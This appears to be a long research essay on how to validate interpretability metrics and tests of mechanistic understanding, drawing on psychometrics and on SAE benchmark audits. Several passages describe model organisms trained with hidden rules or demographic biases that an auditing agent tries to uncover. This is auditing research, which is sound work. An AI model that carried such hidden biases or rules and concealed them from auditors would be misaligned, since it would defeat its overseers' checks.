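Ordinary trained networks have no verified explanation to compare against, so nobody can be sure how far a high score reflects a correct explanation. Researchers can instead build networks whose mechanisms they know, change those mechanisms or the accuracy of an explanation, and see whether the score changes accordingly.

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies what every component does, so explanations of the transformer can be checked against it. Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, contains transformers trained under constraints. They were trained to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would, with a penalty for any effect on the output from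 components outside the intended circuit.

Other researchers build "model organisms", which are language models they train to show some behaviour, such as a bias or a hidden rule. These are much closer to the models that companies deploy, but the ground truth is less complete. The builders know what the model does and which data made it do so, but not which attention heads are responsible. An auditor who discovers the bias may therefore learn nothing about its mechanism.

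When the ground truth is known, researchers can also test the metrics. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined scores for how well a learned representation recovers the true factors behind some data. They constructed the representations from the true factors by known transformations instead of training them, so any misleading score had to come from the metric. The tests usually used five factors and 1,000 samples.

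One common metric, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each true factor with a learned code (one number in the representation) and averages the correlations. A high value is supposed to mean that the representation keeps the factors separate. But take two factors z₁ and z₂ with equal variance, and two codes that mix them, 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. If r is the correlation between the factors, each code's correlation with its own factor is

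(2 + r) / √(5 + 4r)

The MCC is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when they correlate at r = 0.9. The codes mix the factors in the same proportions in both cases, so the increase comes from the correlation in the data. Joshi and colleagues found that correlated factors could raise MCC as high as 0.97 for representations that failed to separate them.

MCC also depends on the number of codes, because among enough random codes some will match a factor by luck. For a representation unrelated to the data, MCC grows roughly as √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of codes and n the number of samples. With 10,000 codes and 100 samples, it is about 0.43. DCI-D, which measures whether each code is informative about only one factor, stayed perfect even when the representation had lost nine factors out of ten. R², the share of a factor's variance that a linear formula can predict from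 the codes, was more reliable in most of these tests, but it does not distinguish separated factors from mixed ones.

Similar problems arise in synthetic tests of SAE metrics. Joshi and colleagues could see the scores rise while recovery stayed the same, which is awkward for anyone who defines recovery by one of these scores. These results also show that Borsboom's definition of validity is easy to satisfy. Better recovery raises MCC in many settings, so MCC would count as a valid test of recovery under his definition, even though ranking two representations by MCC could put them in the wrong order.

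### How the test network affects the score

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) suggests that scores on model organisms depend partly on how the organism was built. Wang and colleagues point out that builders usually check whether the intended behaviour is present, but rarely what the training has damaged. They compared organisms with the models they came from on general knowledge, quality of conversation, and how natural their reasoning and activations looked.

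Wang, Bau and Wallace first returned to two existing collections of models. In one, small models had learned a hidden rule for whether to buy a car. Eighty of these kept 86 per cent of the original model's score for conversation and 47 per cent for natural reasoning. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained all eighty on the same rules by a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a network's intermediate activations already favour. Its ability to help an agent recover the rule improved most in the models whose knowledge and conversation had improved most. In the other collection, of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge.

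They also built their own organisms, medical models with a bias about the patient's sex, age or race. An auditing agent questioned each of 163 models, with or without interpretability tools, and tried to describe the bias. It did best on race and worst on age. Among the race-biased models, the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, revealed more of the bias in those with more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among the sex-biased models, it revealed less of the bias in those that were better at conversation (−0.40). Steering the models towards honesty helped the auditor describe the race bias but made it worse at describing the age bias.

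All 163 models showed their bias often enough to count as successfully trained, so these differences aren't simply due to some models lacking a bias to find. But Wang, Bau and Wallace state that their evidence is correlational. A damaged model may be harder to interpret, or different training methods may produce the same bias through different mechanisms, some of which are easier to find. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the true mechanisms aren't known.

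A tool's score on one organism depends on both the tool's quality and the organism's properties. Comparing two tools on the same organism would not fully separate these effects, because the steering results suggest that tools and organisms interact, as methods and tasks did in Khadka's experiments.

### Whether built networks resemble trained ones

Critics can reasonably say that success on a built network proves little about ordinary ones. A tool might rely on the unusually clean weights of a compiled transformer, or on traces that narrow training leaves in a model organism's activations. Failure is also inconclusive, because the logit lens did worse on the organisms that training had damaged most.

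Wang, Bau and Wallace try to reduce the gap by moving an organism's weights part of the way back towards those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

One age-biased model showed the bias as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and the bias fell below the threshold only when q was 0.6 or lower. As q fell, medical accuracy recovered from 82 per cent of the original model's level towards 97 per cent, so some of the damage to accuracy was unnecessary. Another recommended remedy, adding ordinary conversations to the training data, made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up habits such as bullet points from the added text.

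These checks compare the organisms' text and some of their activations with those of a normal model. They can't show that a bias learned from 2,000 synthetic examples has the same kind of mechanism as one absorbed by accident from billions of documents. Wang, Bau and Wallace also warn that builders could over-optimise for their measures of realism. Built networks are still useful for finding faults in a metric, because a metric that gives a high score to a representation known to be wrong is faulty whether or not the network is realistic. But researchers who use a built network to predict how well a tool will work on a deployed model have to assume that the two networks are alike in the ways that affect the tool's performance.

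### Whether understanding exists apart from the scores

The causal account seems to require evidence that the attribute exists, but for most psychological attributes the only evidence is the test scores that the attribute is supposed to explain. Borsboom and colleagues admit that "circularity looms", and reply that every causal account of measurement has this problem. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben rejects the causal account.

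For explanations of built networks, the circularity is easy to avoid, because anyone can compare the explanation with the program that Tracr compiled. Someone must still choose how much detail a complete explanation should contain. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can be measured. Two physical laws connect these quantities, so temperature and current determine the other two. A representation that holds only temperature and current therefore loses no information, but it describes the circuit at a different level from one that holds all four. The right level depends on the task. Once someone has chosen it, whether the representation matches is a matter of fact.

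For researchers, the experiment with the missing backup heads would give evidence beyond the scores, since the experimenters would know what they had taught. It would show that people's beliefs about a network cause their answers. Few people doubt this, but the causal account needs more, because a test of mechanistic understanding is supposed to respond to how much a person understands. One researcher may know exactly how the name movers copy a name and nothing about how the model detects the repetition, while another knows the reverse. Experimenters could confirm that each researcher's mental model causes her answers without finding any fact about which of them understands GPT-2 Small better.

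## Accounts of validity between operationalism and realism

Showing that researchers' beliefs cause their answers does not establish which researcher understands a network better. Psychologists faced a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, and some concluded that a test can be valid even if its tasks don't define the trait and nobody has proven that the trait causes the scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a theory that connects it to other things. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane evaluated the claims people make from test scores rather than the test itself.

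### Meaning from a network of laws

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests can be checked against an outside standard. For example, an employer who tests applicants by having them move blocks can check whether high scorers become good workers. Personality tests usually have no such standard. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that, for these tests, the investigator has to ask which constructs account for the differences in scores.

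"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what it measures. But if a psychologist says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and other evidence is then needed to decide between them. The test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A measure of ambition should correlate with class and vocational aims, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

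This reasoning relies on a theory of what anxiety goes with. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws that may be only statistical. A law can connect two observations, two constructs, or a construct and an observation, but some of the laws must involve observations. Psychologists learn more about anxiety by adding laws to the network or making the existing ones more exact.

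Unlike a strict operationalist, Cronbach and Meehl can say that two very different procedures measure the same thing. Physicists need different procedures to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, but their theory connects both procedures to the same quantity. Cronbach and Meehl can also explain how a test improves on the standard first used to validate it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

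Unlike Borsboom, they do not require proof that the construct exists, and they write that a construct is "at best adopted". Their account leaves constructs somewhat vague. Psychologists don't know all the laws that involve anxiety, so they don't yet know precisely what anxiety is. People who accept different networks can also draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't.

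### Validity as a justified interpretation

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, asks whether the interpretation of a score is valid, and describes two main ways it can fail to be. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct, as a test of mechanistic understanding would if it asked for predictions but never for the steps behind them. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct reliably affects the scores, as football did in the reading test. This can make a test too hard, as a wordy science exam is for poor readers, or too easy, as a sight-reading test is for a musician who has already practised the piece. A test on the indirect-object circuit would likewise be too easy for an agent that has read the paper on it.

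Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that an American council of mathematics teachers adopted. Similarly, a tester who marks written accounts of a circuit has to decide whether clear writing is part of understanding the circuit.

Messick also counts the consequences of testing as evidence. Suppose a regulator approves networks whose developers pass a test of understanding, and some of these networks later fail badly. For Messick, the failures count against the interpretation of the scores only if they came from a fault in the measurement, such as a part of understanding that the test left out.

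Messick lists six aspects of validity, from the content of the tasks to the social effects of their use, and collecting evidence on all of them could take enormous effort. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* describes Kane's approach as an attempt to simplify this work. Kane asks the tester to write out the inferences from the score to the claim, state what each one assumes, and then look for evidence for and against those assumptions. A modest claim needs fewer assumptions and therefore less evidence.

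Kane illustrated this with a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and examined seven assumptions. Messick objected that none of them covered the use of a total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. Kane's method has no built-in safeguard against a missing assumption. The same omission would matter in interpretability, where a researcher who predicts ablations well but can't find faults may get the same total as someone with the opposite strengths.

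### Measurement theory in machine learning

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought these ideas into research on fair algorithms. They ask researchers to write down a measurement model, like the one for the reading test, and make its assumptions explicit. Even measuring height involves assumptions. The average of many measurements approaches the true height if the errors average out to zero. Errors from a decent ruler do, but errors in the heights people report on dating websites don't, because both men and women overstate their height, and men overstate it more. Collecting more profiles would not remove this error, and collecting more self-ratings of understanding would not remove theirs if the illusion of explanatory depth inflates them.

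The teacher evaluations they describe resemble a common way of scoring explanations. Many American school districts estimate how effective a teacher is from changes in students' test scores, using a model that assumes these scores fully capture effectiveness. Barez and colleagues likewise measure an explanation's utility only by the predictions it improves. Anyone who called this utility the explanation's quality would also have to assume that nothing else about the explanation matters.

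Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish disputes about how to measure a construct from disputes about what the construct is. They argue that people who seem to be arguing about mathematical definitions of fairness often disagree about fairness itself. Interpretability has disputes of both kinds. Researchers who agree on what a circuit should explain can use experiments to choose between ablations. Khalifa and de Regt disagree about what understanding is, and no experiment on GPT-2 Small would settle that. In 2025, Hanna Wallach and other colleagues extended the argument to the evaluation of generative AI. They want evaluators to define a broad concept explicitly before building any instrument, so that others can challenge the definition separately from the instrument.

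Benchmark designers have often neglected this kind of work. *Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapted Kane's method to benchmarks. They write the general form of the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the set of scores for the models F, A is the set of assumptions and I is the conclusion. One of their cases is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best error rate on it fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress on classifying images in general. When another team collected new photographs by the original procedure, the models did 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their order stayed the same. The scoring rule was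 also generous, because it accepted any answer whose five guesses included the right label. A model could call a miniature schnauzer a miniature schnauzer, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, and get full marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but gives weaker support to claims about their error rates elsewhere.

Interpretability researchers can't rely on rankings so easily, because even within GPT-2 Small, whether EAP-IG or Khadka's agent ranked higher depended on the behaviour being studied.

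Interpreting poor scores also requires assumptions. In 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes such as school grades for a group of 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, concluding from this that such outcomes are unpredictable requires assuming that the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough and it included the relevant facts about the teenagers. Similarly, researchers would have to have tried a wide range of methods before the lack of a published solution for ARC's 432-parameter network counted as evidence that nobody can explain it.

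### Freiesleben's case for nomological networks

When researchers say that a language model can reason, readers expect from it what they would expect from a person who can reason. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) asks which account of validity could justify such language and chooses Cronbach and Meehl's.

He rejects Borsboom's causal account because it requires the capability to exist inside the model, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess morality as an internal attribute instead of merely behaving as if it did. He considers three replies:

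- A realist could point to circuits that produce a behaviour. Freiesleben answers that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, and not for anything as broad as reasoning.
- A realist could stop ascribing capabilities to models altogether. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because such language helps people to describe and predict what models do.
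- A realist could identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But success on one kind of task doesn't cause success on another, so the account would lose its causal content and come close to the nomological one.

Freiesleben objects to Messick and Kane for a different reason. Their accounts don't require proof that anything exists, but he thinks they make validity depend on so many considerations, including ethical ones, that it is hard to tell where anyone establishes it. More importantly for him, they offer little help in working out what a construct such as reasoning is. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network, and Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues have built such networks into an inferential framework for evaluating AI.

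Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence make up broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor explains why the capabilities correlate. Researchers would design a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a score for reasoning, and check the correlations across many models. Reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If the data don't fit these predictions, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong, and he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

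Only some of this argument carries over from a model's capabilities to someone's understanding of the model. The objection to realism is weaker for human researchers, because Freiesleben allows that realism may be defensible for human minds, and a researcher's mental model could reasonably be a cause of her answers. The objection remains as strong for automated agents. Freiesleben's discussion of circuits also implies that a realist who cites a circuit as proof that a model can reason is relying on researchers' understanding of that circuit, which is what a test of mechanistic understanding is supposed to measure.

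His objection to the inferential account applies unchanged to mechanistic understanding. A tester who argues from a score to "she understands this network" has to say what understanding is, and Kane's method doesn't provide a definition.

The practical side of Freiesleben's proposal is much harder to apply to mechanistic understanding, which has no equivalent of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, only philosophers' accounts and a few experiments on related topics. Freiesleben also relies on it being easy to run another benchmark on the same model. This is true of an automated agent, but researchers are few and busy, and one who has learned a circuit for the first test can't unlearn it for the second. So although his argument gives a good reason to want a nomological network for mechanistic understanding, it gives much less reason to expect a good one soon.

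### A small network for mechanistic understanding

A first draft might contain these relations:

| Variable | Expected relation with understanding |
|---|---|
| Access to weights and activations, not just outputs | Raises it |
| Study of a correct explanation | Raises it |
| Study of an explanation with a planted error | Causes mistakes on the questions the error affects |
| Predicting interventions that nobody has published | Strong |
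| Repairing a planted fault without causing new ones | Strong |
| Predicting ordinary outputs | Moderate, since people can learn these without looking inside |
| Recalling published circuits | Weak when the network is new |
| Confidence in one's own understanding | Weak |
| Computing budget | None, if everyone attempts the same tasks |

A test score can also correlate too strongly with a variable it is expected to track. Cronbach and Meehl expect children's intelligence scores to rise with age, but they would be suspicious of a question that correlated with age at 0.95. Similarly, if everyone with access to a network's weights passed a test of mechanistic understanding and everyone else failed, the test would probably be measuring access.

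The row on ordinary outputs has a precedent in the empathy tests of the 1950s. Psychologists scored a judge's empathy by how well he predicted the questionnaire answers of someone he had observed briefly. Cronbach and Meehl report a mathematical argument that the scores depended partly on how the judge perceived people in general, so a high score did not show that he understood the person he had observed. Similarly, someone with good general beliefs about language models could predict many of GPT-2 Small's answers without knowing anything about its heads.

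Their method also gives rough bounds on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose researchers define understanding as independent of recall, and scores on a repair task correlate at 0.5 with recall of published circuits and at 0.6 with success at predicting new interventions. Then at least 25 per cent (0.5²) of the reliable variance is irrelevant and at least 36 per cent (0.6²) seems relevant, so understanding would account for between 36 and 75 per cent. The lower figure is tentative because repair and prediction might both depend on something else, such as programming skill.

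The upper bound also depends on whether Khalifa or de Regt is right. On Khalifa's account, a student who recalls a correct explanation understands the network a little, so recall and understanding aren't independent and the 25 per cent isn't all error. The calculation could still hold on de Regt's account.

The draft implies that a tool for looking inside a network should help people or agents understand it. But in Wang, Bau and Wallace's experiments, steering medical models towards honesty made an auditing agent worse at describing their age bias. Cronbach and Meehl allow three responses to such a result: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. The first seems most likely here, because the auditor had to say what the model did, not how it did it. But one could easily explain away every awkward result like this, so Cronbach and Meehl demand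 new data before anyone trusts a revised test or theory.

### From one score to "this mechanism is understood"

Kane's method can be tried on an invented case. A researcher looks at 50 ablations of heads in GPT-2 Small and predicts whether each will cut the margin between the right and wrong names by more than half. She is right about 40 of them, and her team announces that the mechanism is understood. The inferences below mostly follow Freiesleben and Zezulka, with a step for scoring added at the start:

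| Inference | Claim it reaches | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | She was right about 40 of 50 ablations | The method of ablation and the cut-off are sensible |
| Generalisation | She would be right about 80 per cent of similar ablations | The 50 are a fair sample, and she hadn't seen the results |
| Extrapolation | She would also do well at finding and repairing faults | Success at prediction carries over to other tasks |
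| Conceptualisation (weakest link) | She understands how the model picks the name | Nothing except understanding explains her success |
| Decision | "This mechanism is understood" | Her understanding is good enough for the purpose |

In the scoring step, switching from logits to probabilities can change which components seem to matter most, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. A tester can repeat the analysis both ways to check for this. She can also estimate the uncertainty in the generalisation. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so the researcher's true rate is probably between 69 and 91 per cent. More ablations would narrow the range. The tester can check the extrapolation by setting the other tasks.

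Conceptualisation is harder to establish because the tester has to rule out every other explanation of the score. Removing a single head usually makes little difference to a network. If only 12 of the 50 ablations had a large effect, someone who answered "no" every time would get 38 right, just two fewer than the researcher. A balanced set of ablations would solve that problem, but the researcher might also remember the published results, or guess that heads near the output matter most. Each alternative explanation needs its own control, and the tester can plan controls only for those she thinks of. Collecting more data of the same kind would make her more certain of the 80 per cent score but would not show what produced it.

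Even an explanation that has passed its tests may be partly wrong. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that proposed contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both explanations were partly correct, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. A reader of only one of the first two papers could reasonably have thought the mechanism was understood.

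The decision step goes from one researcher's score to the conclusion that "this mechanism is understood", without specifying who understands it. If that researcher leaves the team, her colleagues may be unable to predict anything. The required score also depends on the purpose, since 80 per cent might be enough to choose the next experiment but far too low to certify a medical system.

Lan and colleagues propose a system for the whole field, similar to Kane's method, that traces each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on. They add that checklists can give a false sense of rigour. For Kane, the inferences are like the spans of a bridge, so thorough work on scoring and generalisation can't make up for a gap in conceptualisation.

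### Whether a network fixes what a term refers to

Borsboom and colleagues object that a network gives a term a meaning without showing what it refers to, and they think that few if any of psychology's theoretical terms can be identified this way. In the draft network, for example, nearly every row would still be plausible if "skill at experimenting on language models" replaced "understanding". A skilled experimenter would also make good use of the weights, predict new interventions and repair faults, regardless of how confident she was or how well she remembered papers.

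The row about planted errors is the exception, because general skill doesn't explain why someone who learned the circuit without its backup heads would miss exactly the questions that involve those heads. So the strand that most determines what "understanding" means is a causal experiment, which a realist would also have chosen.

Freiesleben replies that the problem may be the simple nomological networks psychologists have used, and that richer ones could do better. Cronbach and Meehl had already conceded that an incomplete network leaves the meaning of its constructs underdetermined. Psychologists studying anxiety can tolerate this because they can keep adding laws, but it is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know now whether a score measures understanding or experimental skill.

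The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron worry that researchers neglect theory when they validate measures. Schimmack similarly complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks. As a result, he says, nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

This criticism applies to what researchers do, not to the account itself, since Cronbach and Meehl wanted a theory explicit enough for others to reject. The same habit could arise in interpretability. A team might report that its new score correlates at 0.6 with faithfulness and at 0.7 with how well engineers say they understand the network, and offer both figures as evidence that the score measures understanding. But faithfulness can improve without anyone understanding more, and engineers may overrate what they know. Under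 the draft nomological network, the 0.7 would count against the score.

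## The hypothesis that understanding is a single trait

The single-trait hypothesis holds that mechanistic understanding is one attribute, that more of it raises scores on every well-made test, and that nothing else links the tests to each other. It predicts how large the correlation between two scores should be, which makes an observed correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 easier to judge. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a factor analysis that checks these predictions on people or automated agents. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

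### What one trait implies

In statistical terms, the hypothesis is a reflective model with one factor. The score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

This is the same model as for the reading test, except that f now stands for understanding and each test has its own loading λᵢ. With several tests, the model also requires that the e's be unrelated to each other. Then, among researchers who understand a network equally well, those who are good at predicting ablations should be no better than the rest at repairing faults. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) traces this separation of shared variance from test-specific variance to Charles Spearman's 1904 work.

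If the scores and f all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for predicting ablations, 0.7 for locating a mechanism, 0.6 for repairing a fault and 0.5 for describing what a head does. The correlations must then be:

| | Locating (0.7) | Repairing (0.6) | Describing (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
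| Locating (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Repairing (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and multiplying the two correlations gives the same answer each time:

0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Each product contains every loading once, so it equals 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5. The products must be equal whatever the loadings are, so a tester can check the hypothesis without knowing the loadings. Three tests would not be enough, because she could nearly always find three loadings that reproduce their three correlations exactly.

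Suppose that predicting and locating both require the same patching software, and that skill with it raises their correlation from 0.56 to 0.70. The first product becomes 0.21 while the other two stay at 0.168. A single factor no longer fits the correlations, because people with equal understanding would still differ in their skill with the software, which would affect both scores.

Real correlations vary by chance, so the products never match exactly. Researchers therefore use confirmatory factor analysis, which, as *AI Cartography* (2026) explains, tests whether the scores still covary once the construct is held fixed. They judge the result by conventional cut-offs, which can conflict. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied four criteria to eight ability scores for language models. Two favoured three factors, one favoured two, and the fourth missed its cut-off for a close fit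 no matter how many factors were used. The only firm conclusion was that there were at least two abilities. A study of mechanistic understanding could easily leave the number of abilities just as uncertain.

### One trait across bearers and networks

The hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, understanding of any one network is a single trait, but someone who understands GPT-2 Small well may understand other networks badly. The stronger version adds that the same people tend to do well on every network. Either way, comparing understanding between two kinds of bearer, or one person's understanding of two networks, requires tests that work the same way for both.

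Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives William Meredith's definition of 1993, which in the present case becomes

F(score | understanding, group) = F(score | understanding)

where F is the distribution of scores. Once the tester knows how much someone understands, learning whether that someone is a person or an agent should not change the score she expects.

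According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), researchers usually check measurement invariance by testing whether the same factors appear in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts (the expected scores at f = 0) are equal. Suppose that human researchers score 40 + 10f on a test about circuits, where f is their level of understanding, and that agents score 55 + 10f because they have memorised the literature. The loadings are equal but the intercepts differ, so an agent scores 15 points more than a person who understands the network equally well. If the agents instead scored 55 + 2f, a gain of 10 points would mean one more unit of understanding for a person and five more for an agent. The agents' advantage might disappear on a network that nobody has written about, so invariance can fail for one network and hold for another.

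Personality questionnaires given to language models show how badly this kind of hypothesis can fail. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* describes a 2023 study in which Florian Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard questionnaire about five traits.

This 2026 paper reports that the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points, and that their answers did not group into the five traits. The factor model fitted very badly even where Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistent the answers to a set of questions are with one another, looked good. Agents' scores on a test of understanding could likewise be very consistent even if the test did not measure the same thing in them as in people.

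### What comparisons of SAEs show

If the quality of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a single trait, better SAEs should do better on every good measure of it. SAEs don't understand anything themselves, but researchers have collected far more scores for them than for people.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. Some metrics concern reconstruction. Others test whether a single SAE feature matches a known concept, or whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which texts activate it. Several test how cleanly the SAE separates concepts. One of these tests whether the SAE can be used to make a model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

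Better scores on the usual proxies, reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably mean better scores on the other metrics. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct the activations from its first few features alone, then from progressively larger sets. It reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the other designs but separated concepts much better, and this advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

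Someone who thinks understanding is a single trait could drop reconstruction from the indicators. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one feature active at a time and provide no insight, which is some reason to drop it. But each metric dropped needs a reason of this kind. If metrics are dropped merely because they disagree with the others, one factor will fit the rest even if understanding is not a single trait.

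The disagreement might also come from faulty metrics. Chanin (2026) audited six of the suite's evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, including two that delete sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to recognise a profession partly by gender, deletes the SAE features most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features most important for recognising one profession and tests whether classifiers for other professions still work.

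Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was about 0.2 per cent of the average score for sae-probes, which trains simple classifiers on a few SAE features across 113 datasets, and 23 per cent for TPP with 50 features deleted. A researcher who ran that TPP test once on each of two SAEs would need their scores to differ by 0.083 to conclude that one was better, and the average score was only 0.094.

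Over a long training run, TPP with 50 or more features deleted fell in all four SAEs that Chanin followed, and SCR at its usual setting of ten fell in two. Taken at face value, these declines would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

### Tests with known features

Chanin checked whether the metrics measure the right thing using artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Each artificial activation is a sum of a few of 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features can occur only when a broader one does, just as a golden retriever must be a dog. The SAE receives only the sums, but the researchers know which directions went into each one.

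When the true features are known, researchers can measure how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones, and how accurately its features activate when the true features are present. The first score is called MCC, like the metric that Joshi and colleagues criticised, but it compares directions instead of correlating values across the data, so correlated factors don't inflate it in the same way. Matryoshka SAEs again had the best features despite poor reconstruction. Another design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction without learning the true features. The gap between reconstruction and feature quality therefore doesn't depend on flaws in the metrics used for real language models.

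Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and computed the rank correlation of each metric with both measures of the truth:

| Metric | With matching directions | With accurate activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for a single true feature, 16 SAE features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 features deleted | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | +0.65 | +0.41 |
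| SCR, 500 features deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Even at SCR's better setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The third row is hard to reconcile with a single trait. If one factor explained all the scores, and both ground-truth measures rose with it, then any metric's correlations with the two measures would have the same sign. TPP with 500 deletions correlates positively with one and negatively with the other. The likely reason is sparsity. In most of the designs, SAEs that let more features be active at once matched the true directions about as well or slightly better, but their features were active more often when they shouldn't have been. So even when measured against the ground truth, SAE quality in this experiment consists of at least two separate properties. A researcher could still average them into an index, as in a formative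 model, where the components need not correlate.

Chanin also repeated the tests on three variants of the artificial data. SCR's correlation with matching directions ranged from +0.90 on one variant to −0.10 on another. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so neither number is precise, but a difference that large suggests SCR isn't invariant across networks.

### Two averages that rest on four SAEs each

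Real networks have no ground truth to compare the metrics with, so Chanin measured how well the metrics agree with each other. The average rank correlation between metrics was +0.44 for SAEs of very different designs and +0.08 for Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting. At first sight, this suggests that the metrics measure something in common when the SAEs are dissimilar, but almost nothing in common when they are similar.

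The first average covers 30 metrics, which make 435 pairs, and the second covers 17. But in each case all the metrics rank the same four SAEs. With four items, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8, and only 11 values are possible. Two random rankings of four items have a correlation of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Adding metrics doesn't help much, because they would all rank the same four SAEs. Many of the metrics are also one test at several settings, which ought to raise the agreement, although sparse probing with one feature and with ten correlated at −0.4 among the similar SAEs.

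Neither average is therefore strong evidence about SAEs in general. The 200 or more SAEs in *SAEBench* would be a much better basis for a factor analysis.

### How a single trait can look like several

Even with many more SAEs, weak agreement would not by itself refute a single trait. Noise in the scores lowers every correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

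If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.06, or about 0.15.

Reliabilities that low are realistic for similar SAEs. Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants from three random seeds and split each metric's variance by source. Differences between the variants accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in sae-probes with one feature and 9 per cent in SCR with ten deletions. The rest came from the seeds and from changes during training. If these shares were reliabilities, the two metrics would correlate at only √(0.27 × 0.09), or 0.16, even if they reflected the same attribute. This figure is rough because Chanin points out that the shares aren't quite the usual reliability coefficient, and averaging over a training run removes some of the noise.

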